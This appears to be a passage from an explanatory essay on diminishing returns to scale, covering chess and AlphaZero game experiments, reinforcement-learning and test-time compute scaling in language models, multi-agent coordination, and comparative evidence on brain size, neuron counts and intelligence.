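| Search depths (plies) | Deeper version wins | Draws | Deeper version loses | Elo gain |
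|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 |

Each extra ply still multiplied the work, but the Elo gain fell by half, so Elo grew more slowly than the logarithm of the work. Draws account for much of the decline. The deeper version lost about as often at every depth, but more and more of its wins turned into draws, as one would expect if both players were making fewer serious mistakes. Among games with a winner, the deeper version won 85% at seven plies and 75% at twelve, so an extra ply was worth somewhat less even without the draws. Heinz wanted to repeat the test with other programs, in case the decline was peculiar to Fritz.

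### Three regimes in one game

Later programs learned to play instead of relying on hand-written rules. In DeepMind's AlphaZero method, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses those suggestions to look ahead. The search finds better moves than the network would alone, and the network then learns from them. By repeating this process in games against itself, the program can go from random moves to superhuman play.

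In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) applied this method to Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex has simple rules on a board of any size, and an existing program plays it perfectly on boards of up to 9 by 9. Jones trained about 200 agents on boards from 3 by 3 upward, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons.

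On every board, the best strength available for a given amount of training compute at first stayed at the level of random play, then rose by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, and stopped at perfect play. The curve therefore has a threshold, a logarithmic stretch and a ceiling, and a researcher who saw only one of these parts could mistake it for the whole curve.

The size of the board determined where the stretches began and ended. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for any improvement by four and the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Going from a 3 by 3 board to a 9 by 9 board therefore raised the threshold for any improvement about 4,000-fold and the compute needed for perfect play about 118,000-fold. Jones could predict the curves for large boards from those for small ones, so someone could foresee the threshold by testing an easier version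 of the same task.

An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. Jones compares this to a simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent also wins two thirds of the time. If agents followed the same rule, their Bradley–Terry strength would be proportional to compute, as if each had a pool of strategies and the one with the best strategy won. Jones considers the match a coincidence unless it also holds in other games.

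In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, repeating each run with six random seeds. Playing strength grew as the 0.55th power of training compute in both games, or about 220 Elo points per tenfold increase. With long enough training, it grew as roughly the 0.88th power of the number of parameters. In Connect Four, Elo kept rising logarithmically until the agents were within ten points of a perfect player.

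Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex gave a much steeper slope. They suggest the games might differ, or the cause might be that Jones made networks deeper as well as wider while they only widened theirs. They also tested whether a network's loss, meaning its prediction error, could stand in for its playing strength. On positions with known solutions, loss was a poor predictor of how play improved with scale, so even in a game with exact answers, a loss curve may not show what a larger network gains.

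### Sixty years of faster computers

The historical record covers a much wider range of computing power than experiments on one program, though those experiments keep the method fixed. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected results for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and for Go programs since 1990. (This is Neil Thompson of MIT, not the Thompson who experimented with Belle.) The table compares the paper's estimates with those from the training experiments.

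| Game | What grows | Elo points per tenfold increase | Odds of winning with twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, historical record | Positions searched per second | 242 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Go, historical record | Operations per second | 246 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Hex | Training compute | 500 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training compute | 220 | 1.5 to 1 |

In all four rows, Elo rises with the logarithm of compute. Measured in odds of winning, the returns are more than linear in Hex and less than linear in the other games.

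The two historical slopes probably overstate the effect of hardware, because algorithms improved during the same decades and a line fitted to computing power and strength includes that improvement. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess strength. But they also cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at the level of world champion Garry Kasparov on an ordinary personal computer from 1994, while Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do so in the 1990s. In response to doubts about cause and effect, they point out that engineers in these fields run tests in which more computing improves results. Those tests support the direction of the effect, but not its exact size.

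They found the same shape outside games:

- **Weather.** Each tenfold increase in computing reduced the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. Computing is expensive here partly because doubling a model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the work.
- **Protein folding.** Each tenfold increase added 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of how well a predicted shape matches the real one. Only five programs had usable data.
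- **Oil exploration.** Each tenfold increase raised BP's success rate in exploratory offshore drilling by 43 percentage points, after an adjustment for a decline of 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out. BP's computing grew by about 70% a year, which would have offset roughly ten of those 14 points.

None of these trends can stay linear indefinitely. The error in three-day forecasts, for example, was 3.0 degrees in 2017 and at the historical rate would reach zero after nine more tenfold increases in computing power. The oil estimate comes from a single company because Neil Thompson and colleagues had too little reliable data for three others.

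They also fitted power laws to the same records and got exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. These curves fit about as well as the logarithmic ones. Power laws with such small exponents are hard to distinguish from logarithms, as with the power of 1/20 in the opening section. The records rule out anything close to linear returns on the scales these fields use, but little else.

### Exchanging training for search

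An AlphaZero agent can use compute both to train its network and to look ahead during a game. Jones varied the search during play from one position to 512 and found that an agent with ten times the training compute needed about 15 times less search to reach the same strength. This trade-off held until there was no search left to remove.

This surprised Jones at first, because search during a game seemed to need so much less compute than training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions across every position that might occur. The better choice depends on how often the program will play, because training uses compute once, while a longer search uses extra compute at every move.

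A fixed limit on search compute also changes the best size for a network. A larger network evaluates each position more accurately but more slowly, so the search covers fewer positions. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four agents the same compute per move, strength rose with size among the smaller networks, but the trend did not hold among the largest. Developers of language models face the same choice between a large model with little thinking time and a small one with more.

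### What the o1 chart implies

The two panels of OpenAI's o1 chart, mentioned in the opening section, each plot accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, against compute on a logarithmic axis covering about a hundredfold range. One panel varies the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other the compute the finished model uses to think. Both lines are nearly straight, so the returns to either kind of compute are logarithmic. Ord finds the same pattern in Epoch AI's data on Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, whose accuracy on a set of hard maths problems rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote.

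The two panels also have different slopes. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. An online version of the essay, *How well does RL scale*, reports that a hundredfold increase in training raised o1's accuracy from about 33% to 66%. It also reports a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, based on a later OpenAI chart that adds the model o3. At those rates, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,000 to 7,000 times the training compute, which Ord rounds up to 10,000.

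By Ord's estimate, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning replaces only about a threefold increase in thinking, whereas in Hex a tenfold increase in training replaced a 15-fold increase in search. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because Hex agents learn everything through self-play, while a language model has already learned a great deal in pretraining. The estimate for language models is also based on one benchmark and on points read from published charts.

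Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the returns to reinforcement learning may be higher than Ord estimates. OpenAI's presenters didn't explain the axis of the o3 chart, so what the chart shows is somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that it probably shows only the compute used for reasoning training, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to train several versions of o1 with very incomplete pretraining.

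Ord expects developers to run out of cheap increases in reinforcement learning, because the recent ones started from a low base. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would have raised the model's total training compute by about a third. A second tenfold increase would have multiplied the total by 3.5, and a third by eight.

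If so, further gains would have to come mainly from longer thinking, which users pay for with every answer. At the rates in the charts, if being right 20% of the time costs one cent per answer, being right 80% of the time costs a dollar. Epoch AI observes that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, which would cut that dollar to a cent in two to three years. But it warns that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, since small models trained to imitate large ones do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

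Comparing slopes also doesn't show where more thinking stops helping. In Hex, each trained agent's strength followed an S-curve as its search grew, eventually levelling off. If reasoning in language models behaves the same way, more thinking can substitute for training only up to a point, after which a developer has to train a better model to improve further.

### Many attempts at one problem

Instead of thinking for longer, a model can make many separate attempts. If it has a probability $p$ of solving a particular problem on each attempt, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) recounts an earlier finding of slower improvement across many problems, where the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell only as a power of the number of attempts. This quantity nearly equals the share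 of problems unsolved when that share is small.

Differences in difficulty between problems can produce this slower decline. Suppose a model's chance of success on one attempt is below 10% for half the problems, below 1% for a quarter, below 0.1% for an eighth, and so on. Its average success rate is then about 23%. The table compares this set of problems with one in which every problem has a 23% chance of being solved on one attempt.

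| Attempts per problem | Unsolved if all problems are equally hard | Unsolved if difficulty varies widely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 7% | 44% |
| 100 | almost none | 23% |
| 1,000 | almost none | 11% |

Ten attempts solve most problems with a success rate well above 10%, so the unsolved ones are roughly the half below it. A hundred attempts leave roughly the quarter below 1%. In this example the number of problems with a chance below $p$ grows as $p^{0.3}$, and the unsolved share after $k$ attempts is

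$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\;0.3\,p^{-0.7}\,dp \approx 0.9\,k^{-0.3}.$$

Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore halves the unsolved share. The curve reflects the mixture of problems, so the same model would have a steeper curve on a benchmark with fewer very hard questions. No single problem follows a power law, just as no single quantum does in the theory of Michaud and colleagues.

This measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, so it is useful only when the user can identify the correct answer, for example with a proof checker or software tests. But a thousand attempts at a medical question may include the correct answer without giving the user any way to find it.

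### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models become less accurate as their reasoning gets longer. Accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high as reasoning got longer, so the researchers built five tasks of their own to find conditions that cause the decline. Longer reasoning did little harm on existing tasks where larger models do worse than small ones, so the two kinds of decline seem to have different causes. Because the researchers designed their tasks to bring out failures, the results can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

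A second case suggests that training can remove the problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made accuracy collapse in an audio model that had not been trained to reason. After ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy fluctuated with no clear benefit from length. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Penalising needless thinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. The return on thinking time therefore depends on how a model has been trained to use it.

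### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning had no counterpart to the pretraining laws until recently. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to look for one. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems, and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the results with a sigmoid:

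$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

- $R(C)$ is the average success rate after training with compute $C$.
- $R_0$ is the success rate at the start.
- $A$ is the ceiling, the rate that the model would approach with unlimited training.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- $B$ sets how steep the rise is.

Their best recipe had a $B$ of about 2 in one set of comparisons, which means the model goes from 9% of its total gain to 91% within a tenfold increase in compute. Unlike the sigmoid in the opening section, this curve also accelerates at first on a linear axis. Each added unit of compute produces a larger gain than the last until $C$ reaches about 58% of $C_{\text{mid}}$. However, Khatri and colleagues left the earliest part of training out of their fits, so the evidence for that acceleration is weak.

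Some changes to the training recipe affected the ceiling, while others only changed how fast the model approached it.

| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | No clear gain |
| A different formula for turning scores into parameter changes | Rose by a large margin | Somewhat faster |
| More attempts before each update of the parameters | Rose | Slower at first |
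| Room for longer reasoning (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Rose | Slower at first |
| A larger model | Rose a lot | Much faster |
| Generating new attempts while training continues | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of averaging and rescaling the scores | Little change | Slight differences |

The larger model, which has 16 expert subnetworks and uses only some of them for each token, outperformed the smaller one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Several of the changes that raised the performance ceiling slowed early progress, so a developer who compared recipes only in short runs would have picked the wrong ones.

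The division between ceiling and speed is less firm than the table suggests. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, then reversed them one at a time. Most of these versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. More precise arithmetic had added nine points to the original recipe, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model trained with the combined recipe. Rounding errors can make training unstable, and the other improvements may have solved the same problem differently. The fitted ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe, and a low ceiling may be due to a fault that a developer can fix.

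In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time closely predicted the results at 100,000. Most of the other forecasts also extrapolated to about twice the compute, and one to nearly three times. Forecasts over this range are useful for planning a training run, but the range is small compared with the many orders of magnitude that pretraining laws cover.

### Ceiling or straight line?

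It may not be possible to measure these ceilings in practice. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that a sigmoid levels off only after very long training, so shorter runs can't reliably identify the ceiling. The paper instead uses a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which closely matches the middle part of a sigmoid.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the two formulas on the same runs. Both explained over 99% of the variation on average, although only one has a ceiling. Forecasts for mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit, but those for coding and planning tasks varied more.

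Pretraining seems to affect how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that measures from pretraining predicted how performance scaled with reinforcement learning, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. For models with 20 million parameters, the only size with enough data to fit a full sigmoid, the pretraining loss also predicted the performance ceiling. These models are tiny by current standards, but if the relation holds for large ones, a developer who has reached the ceiling of reinforcement learning could raise it by pretraining a better model.

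Reinforcement learning may have no general scaling law. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits curves for performance and for the best model size, but argues against scaling laws for arbitrary environments. One difficulty is that the training data change as the model improves, whereas pretraining text stays the same. A model that never happens to find a good strategy may never get the data it needs to learn one.

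### More copies instead of a larger model

A developer with more computing power can also run more copies of the same model. Repeated sampling is the simplest way to do this, since the copies don't need to communicate. If nothing can check the answers, the copies can vote. When a question has two possible answers and each copy decides independently, voting helps only if the model is right more than half the time.

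| Copies voting | Majority is right if each copy is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each copy is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

On a test with both easy and hard questions, adding copies to the vote makes a correct answer nearly certain on the easy ones and very unlikely on the hard ones, so the total score levels off and can fall. Real copies of a model are also not fully independent. They tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct a mistake that they all make.

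Copies that work together on a task must spend part of their computing on coordination. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports on 260 combinations of models, team structures and tasks from six benchmarks. The number of turns, in which one agent reasons and another responds, grew as the 1.724th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team roughly tripled the turns. The most elaborate team structure combined central control with direct communication between agents, and it needed about 44 turns, compared with seven for a single agent.

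The experiment gave teams and single agents the same total amount of reasoning, about 4,800 tokens per task. Spread evenly, this is nearly 700 tokens per turn for a single agent but only about 110 for a hybrid team. A team can manage with this when the work divides into independent parts, such as checking separate documents. When each step needs the result of the last, extra agents can do little except wait and exchange messages, and the team is likely to do worse than one agent with all the tokens.

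*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a paper on teams of agents that write web software, notes that several earlier studies found gains levelling off or reversing as teams grew. Those studies' explanations include repeated work, too little variety among the agents and coordination overhead. Researchers can't yet predict where the reversal will come. The formula in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which uses the model's ability, the type of task and several measures of coordination, explained 46% of the variation in the results used to fit it and 37% in results held back for testing.

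## Evidence from brains

Researchers cannot enlarge a brain and keep everything else the same, as they can with a system in a training experiment, so the evidence comes from comparing existing brains. Species differ enormously in brain size, but they also differ in body, senses and way of life. Human brains are nearly the same in design and differ little in size. A pattern that holds between species may therefore fail between people, and vice versa.

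### Neurons and brain size between species

Researchers used to infer the number of neurons in a brain from its size, because neurons are hard to count. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a faster way to count them. The method turns brain tissue into a uniform liquid containing the cell nuclei, so a few drops represent the whole. A stain then shows which nuclei belong to neurons.

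*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) compares rodents and primates. Larger rodent brains have more and larger neurons, so brain mass grows as the 1.55th power of the number of neurons. Primate neurons stay about the same size, and the exponent is only 1.06. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a rodent brain 35 times as heavy and a primate brain 11 times. The table adds two very large brains, a minke whale's (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025, *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*) and an elephant's (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014, *The elephant brain in numbers*).

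| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Capybara (a giant rodent) | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Human | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The capuchin has a smaller brain than the capybara but a much richer range of behaviour, which is consistent with its having more neurons. A rodent brain of human size would have only about 12 billion neurons, while a primate brain of that size should have about 93 billion, close to the human count. In neuron count, the human brain is therefore an ordinary, though very large, primate brain.

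These comparisons support "more neurons, more intelligence" only as a ranking. Monkeys and rodents have no common scale of intelligence, so the counts can't show whether returns are logarithmic, linear or something else. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability might grow exponentially with the number of neurons, since neurons work in combination, and that it might also have thresholds, but the counts don't test either idea.

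### Elephants and whales

The elephant is a counterexample to the simplest version of the claim, because it has three times as many neurons as a person. But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, and its cortex has only a third as many neurons as the human cortex. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that cortical neurons are the ones that matter for human abilities. They suggest that the extra cerebellar neurons help control the trunk or process the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate.

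That is plausible, but it is a revision made after the fact. The same researchers had previously proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide to ability. The version that counts only cortical neurons needs evidence from other animals.

Whales could provide evidence of how capability scales with neuron count, but estimates of their counts differ by a factor of about twelve. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, counted cells under a microscope in small samples from ten long-finned pilot whales. They estimated that the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, has 37.2 billion neurons, almost twice the human number. They conclude that the number of cortical neurons can't explain why people are more capable than whales.

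Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think such figures are far too high. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in a minke whale, whereas an earlier microscope study estimated 12.8 billion. They predict about 3 billion for a close relative of the pilot whale. They attribute the difference in the minke counts to the earlier study sampling too little tissue. It examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain.

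Random error from small samples probably can't explain the whole gap. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 200 neurons per animal, which gives an error of roughly 7%, and their estimates for the ten whales all fell between 29 and 46 billion, so a twelvefold error would have to be systematic. But the new count comes from a single whale, although it fits the pattern in related land mammals. Counting a pilot whale's neurons with the newer method would be the obvious test.

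If the high figure is right, either pilot whales are much more intelligent than anyone has shown, or a whale neuron contributes less than a human one. A whale neuron could contribute less even if the low figure is right. Minke whale neurons have shorter and less branched input fibres than those of the giraffe, a relative with a much smaller brain, and the minke neurons may use part of their energy to produce heat. Brains with similar neuron counts can therefore differ greatly in what each neuron does.

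### Apes, crows and bees

In 2014 MacLean and colleagues gave the same two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species. In one test, an animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The cylinder was then replaced with a transparent one, and the animal had to go around to the end instead of reaching straight for the food. In the other test, an animal repeatedly found food in one place, then watched a researcher move the food to a new place and had to search there.

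Absolute brain volume predicted success better than brain size relative to the body, and great apes did best. But 23 of the 36 species were primates. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* notes that the correlation with brain size was significant only in monkeys and apes, with no sign of it in other mammals.

In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016), Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues repeated the cylinder test with three species from the crow family.

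| Species | Brain volume | Success on the cylinder test |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 490 cm³ | 94% |
| Chimpanzee | 368 cm³ | 100% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89 cm³ | 80% |
| Raven | 14 cm³ | 100% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7 cm³ | 92% |
| Jackdaw | 5 cm³ | 97% |

Ravens performed as well as chimpanzees despite having brains about one twenty-sixth the size. When Kabadayi and colleagues compared only birds, those with larger brains still did better. Brain size may therefore help within a group that shares a basic design but be a poor guide to performance across groups.

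The test has a ceiling, so two species that both score 100% may differ greatly in ability. It also measures something fairly basic. Self-control usually means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, and Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, doubts that these tests provide insight into its evolution. Parrots are good at waiting for larger rewards, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* asks whether the cylinder test measures their abilities properly. Experience also affects scores. Four of the bird species in the 2014 study improved over ten trials, perhaps because they were learning about transparent surfaces, which the crows had encountered before.

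*Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) reports that songbirds and parrots also have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. That would reduce the chimpanzee's advantage over the raven from 26-fold in brain size to about 13-fold in neuron count, which is still large. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which bird species with more neurons in the pallium, the bird counterpart of the cortex, were also more innovative. Crows and parrots are therefore much clearer evidence against a simple rule linking capability to brain size than against one linking it to neuron count.

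Honeybees are harder to fit into either rule. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, they navigate mazes and landscapes about as well as mammals do, with a brain that weighs about a milligram. An elephant's brain is five million times larger. A tiny system with the right design is therefore enough for some useful tasks, and most of the possible gain from extra neurons must lie in other tasks.

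### Brain size and IQ among people

People with larger brains have slightly higher IQs on average. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) found a correlation of 0.24 across 194 samples totaling more than 26,000 people. Pietschnig's 2015 analysis of about 6,800 people had given the same figure. Other reasonable choices about which studies to include and how to combine them usually gave estimates in the mid-0.20s, though some gave estimates as low as 0.10 or as high as 0.37.

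Researchers are more likely to publish strong correlations, which inflates estimates of the correlation between brain size and intelligence, while short or unreliable IQ tests lower them. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* cites correlations of up to 0.39 in studies with better tests. Nave and colleagues (2019) avoided publication bias by registering their analysis in advance, and found a correlation of 0.19 in about 13,600 people. Their reasoning test took only two minutes, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher.

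The correlation between brain size and IQ is 0.24, so differences in brain size account for about 6% of the variation in IQ. Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain has the higher IQ about 58% of the time.

Larger brains might not cause higher IQs. Good nutrition could increase both, for example, or people with high IQs might tend to marry people with large heads, so that their children inherit both traits. Comparing siblings helps to rule out such explanations, because siblings share their parents and usually their home, and each child inherits a random one of each parent's two copies of a gene. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) found that the sibling with the larger brain tends to have the higher IQ. Herculano-Houzel cites an earlier study that found no significant correlation within families, though a correlation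 this weak is easy to miss in a small sample.

Siblings can still differ in illness or injury, so *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods* (Lee and Morris, 2025) also considers genetic evidence. If brain size affects intelligence, genetic variants that enlarge the brain should usually raise IQ. Variants that raise IQ need not enlarge the brain, because they could work in other ways, such as changing the connections between neurons. In one study, all 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume shifted IQ in the same direction as volume. Of the 243 variants most strongly linked to IQ, only 151 (62%) shifted brain volume in the same direction as IQ, compared with about half expected by chance.

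A causal effect would produce this asymmetry, but the asymmetry became weaker when larger studies added more variants. Lee and Morris think that total volume may be a proxy for the real cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain critical regions. Brain size seems likely to affect IQ, but the mechanism is unknown.

### From a 10% difference to a tenfold one

Adult brain volume has a standard deviation of roughly 10% of the average. With a correlation of 0.2 between volume and IQ, people whose brains are 10% larger than average have IQs about 0.2 standard deviations higher on average, or three points. If every further 10% increase adds the same amount, doubling the volume takes $\ln 2/\ln 1.1 \approx 7.3$ such increases and adds about 1.5 standard deviations, or 22 IQ points. A tenfold increase in volume takes 24.2 such increases and adds 4.8 standard deviations, or 72 points.

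But other curves fit the data equally well. The table compares this logarithmic curve with a straight line and a curve that levels off. All three start with the same gain for the first 10%. Gains are in standard deviations of IQ.

| Brain volume relative to average | Levelling off, $2.2(1-1/s)$ | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.3 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
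| 10 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 18 |

Hardly anyone has a brain more than 30% larger than average. At that size, the three curves differ by less than 1.5 IQ points, far less than people with equally large brains differ from one another. The data therefore can't show which curve is right, but the prediction for a brain ten times the average volume depends almost entirely on the curve chosen, ranging from 2 to 18 standard deviations.

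IQ scores also stop being meaningful at this scale, since a score 4.8 standard deviations above the average already describes roughly one person in a million, and a score 18 standard deviations above describes nobody. The slope may also depend on something other than brain size. Herculano-Houzel's preliminary data on rats of the same age showed no correlation between brain size and number of neurons, and she warns against applying rules found across species to individuals within a species. If larger human brains have other advantages, such as healthier development, enlarging a brain by other means might not bring the same gain.

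### Scaling laws and individual differences

Brain size has only a small effect on people's ability, as the scaling laws of artificial networks would suggest. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, 10% more parameters reduce the part of the error due to limited size by only about 3%, and human brains vary in volume by less than a factor of two. Size therefore doesn't explain why some people make major scientific discoveries and others struggle with simple intellectual tasks.

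There are several possible explanations:

- Small differences in prediction error might lead to large differences in what a person can do. This resembles Pachocki's view that the leaps become larger as a model's loss approaches its floor.
- The differences between people might be small on an absolute scale. IQ tests leave out the many tasks that nearly everyone can do and those that nobody can, so they magnify the range in between.
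- People might differ mainly for reasons unrelated to size. Many slightly harmful mutations could make signals in the brain noisier, for example. A little extra noise would hardly affect recognising a face, but it could ruin a long chain of reasoning, for the same reason that small error rates limit the length of the tasks that AI models complete.
- Some brains might have patterns of connection that make better use of each neuron, like an architecture with a better exponent.

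The correlation with brain size favours the last two, since it leaves about 94% of the variation in IQ to other causes and measurement error. It doesn't exclude the first two, which concern how large the differences actually are. The puzzle's premise is also uncertain, because volume may be a poor guide to the number of neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies in which the number of cortical neurons varied at least twofold between people, in one case from 10 to 25 billion. Some of that range is probably counting error, but neuron counts could differ much more than volumes do.

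### Wiring, delay and energy

Larger brains, like larger teams of AI agents, must devote a greater share of their resources to communication. Neurons send signals along fibres called axons. Bundles of these fibres make up the brain's white matter, while the grey matter contains the cell bodies and most of the connections between neurons. If each neuron were linked to a fixed fraction of the others regardless of brain size, a brain with 100 times as many neurons would need 10,000 times as many links.

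The links would also have to be longer. If a brain becomes twice as wide, signals travel twice as far and must move twice as fast to arrive as quickly as before. According to Scientific American, doubling an axon's width raises its speed by only about 40%, so doubling the speed takes an axon four times as wide. That axon is also twice as long, so it has 32 times its former volume, in a brain with only eight times the volume. The wiring would therefore take up four times its former share of the brain, even if the number of axons stayed the same.

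Larger species have somewhat thicker axons, but signals still take longer to arrive. They take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. In larger brains, each neuron also connects to a smaller fraction of the others, yet white matter still grows faster than grey matter.

Large brains also divide into more specialised regions, with dense connections inside each region and few long ones between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi regards this as a way to save wiring, which doesn't in itself make an animal more intelligent. Having few long connections may even be a disadvantage. In brain-imaging studies, people with more direct communication between regions had higher IQs or better working memory, though one of these studies had only 29 participants.

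Smaller neurons would shorten the distances between cells, and they account for much of the primate advantage. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* reports that cortical volume grows as the 1.65th power of the number of cortical neurons in rodents but as the 0.97th power in primates. A tenfold increase in neurons therefore makes the cortex about 45 times as large in a rodent and about 9 times in a primate.

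But neurons can't shrink indefinitely. An axon fires when gates in its surface open, and heat makes each gate open and close at random. A wide axon has enough gates for this noise to average out. In an axon thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres, a single gate opening by chance can trigger a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

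Energy also limits brain size. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest. Great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons and may spend up to eight hours a day finding food. Herculano-Houzel argues that our ancestors could support more neurons only after they learned to cook, which makes more of the energy in food available. If so, other apes' brains may have stopped growing because the apes couldn't get enough energy from their food, even though more neurons would still have been useful.

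These limits concern the resources an extra neuron needs and how well it can communicate. They make diminishing returns likely in brains, but they don't establish the shape of the curve relating capability to size. They depend on the properties of living cells, so they don't carry over directly to computers, and they are separate from the formal limits on what an artificial network can compute.

### What separated humans from apes

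Gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and humans have about three times as many as gorillas. If ability grew with the logarithm of the number of neurons, the two gaps in ability would be about equal. Most people would say the second is far larger, since only humans have writing, science and cities.

The relation between brain size and IQ among people doesn't explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees either. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 450 grams, less than a third of the human average. By the logarithmic rule above, a person with a brain that small would have an IQ about 2.5 standard deviations below average, or roughly 63. Most people with an IQ of 63 can hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can do. Extrapolating the rule to smaller brains is as unreliable as extrapolating it to larger ones, but the result suggests that the gap involves more than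 the effect of size seen among people.

One explanation is that a primate brain may have to pass a threshold, either a certain number of neurons or a change in design, before language or abstract thought becomes possible. The human neuron count fits the trend for other primates, but that doesn't rule out a change in how the neurons connect. Ability could also jump while the number of neurons grows smoothly, just as a language model's score can jump while its parameter count increases steadily.

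The other main explanation is that language allowed knowledge to accumulate. A chimpanzee has to discover most things for itself or copy them from a few others, while a person can draw on what millions of people have learned. Human brains have hardly grown in the last hundred thousand years, so brain growth can't explain farming, writing or spaceflight. On this view, much of the apparent return to a larger brain comes from better data.

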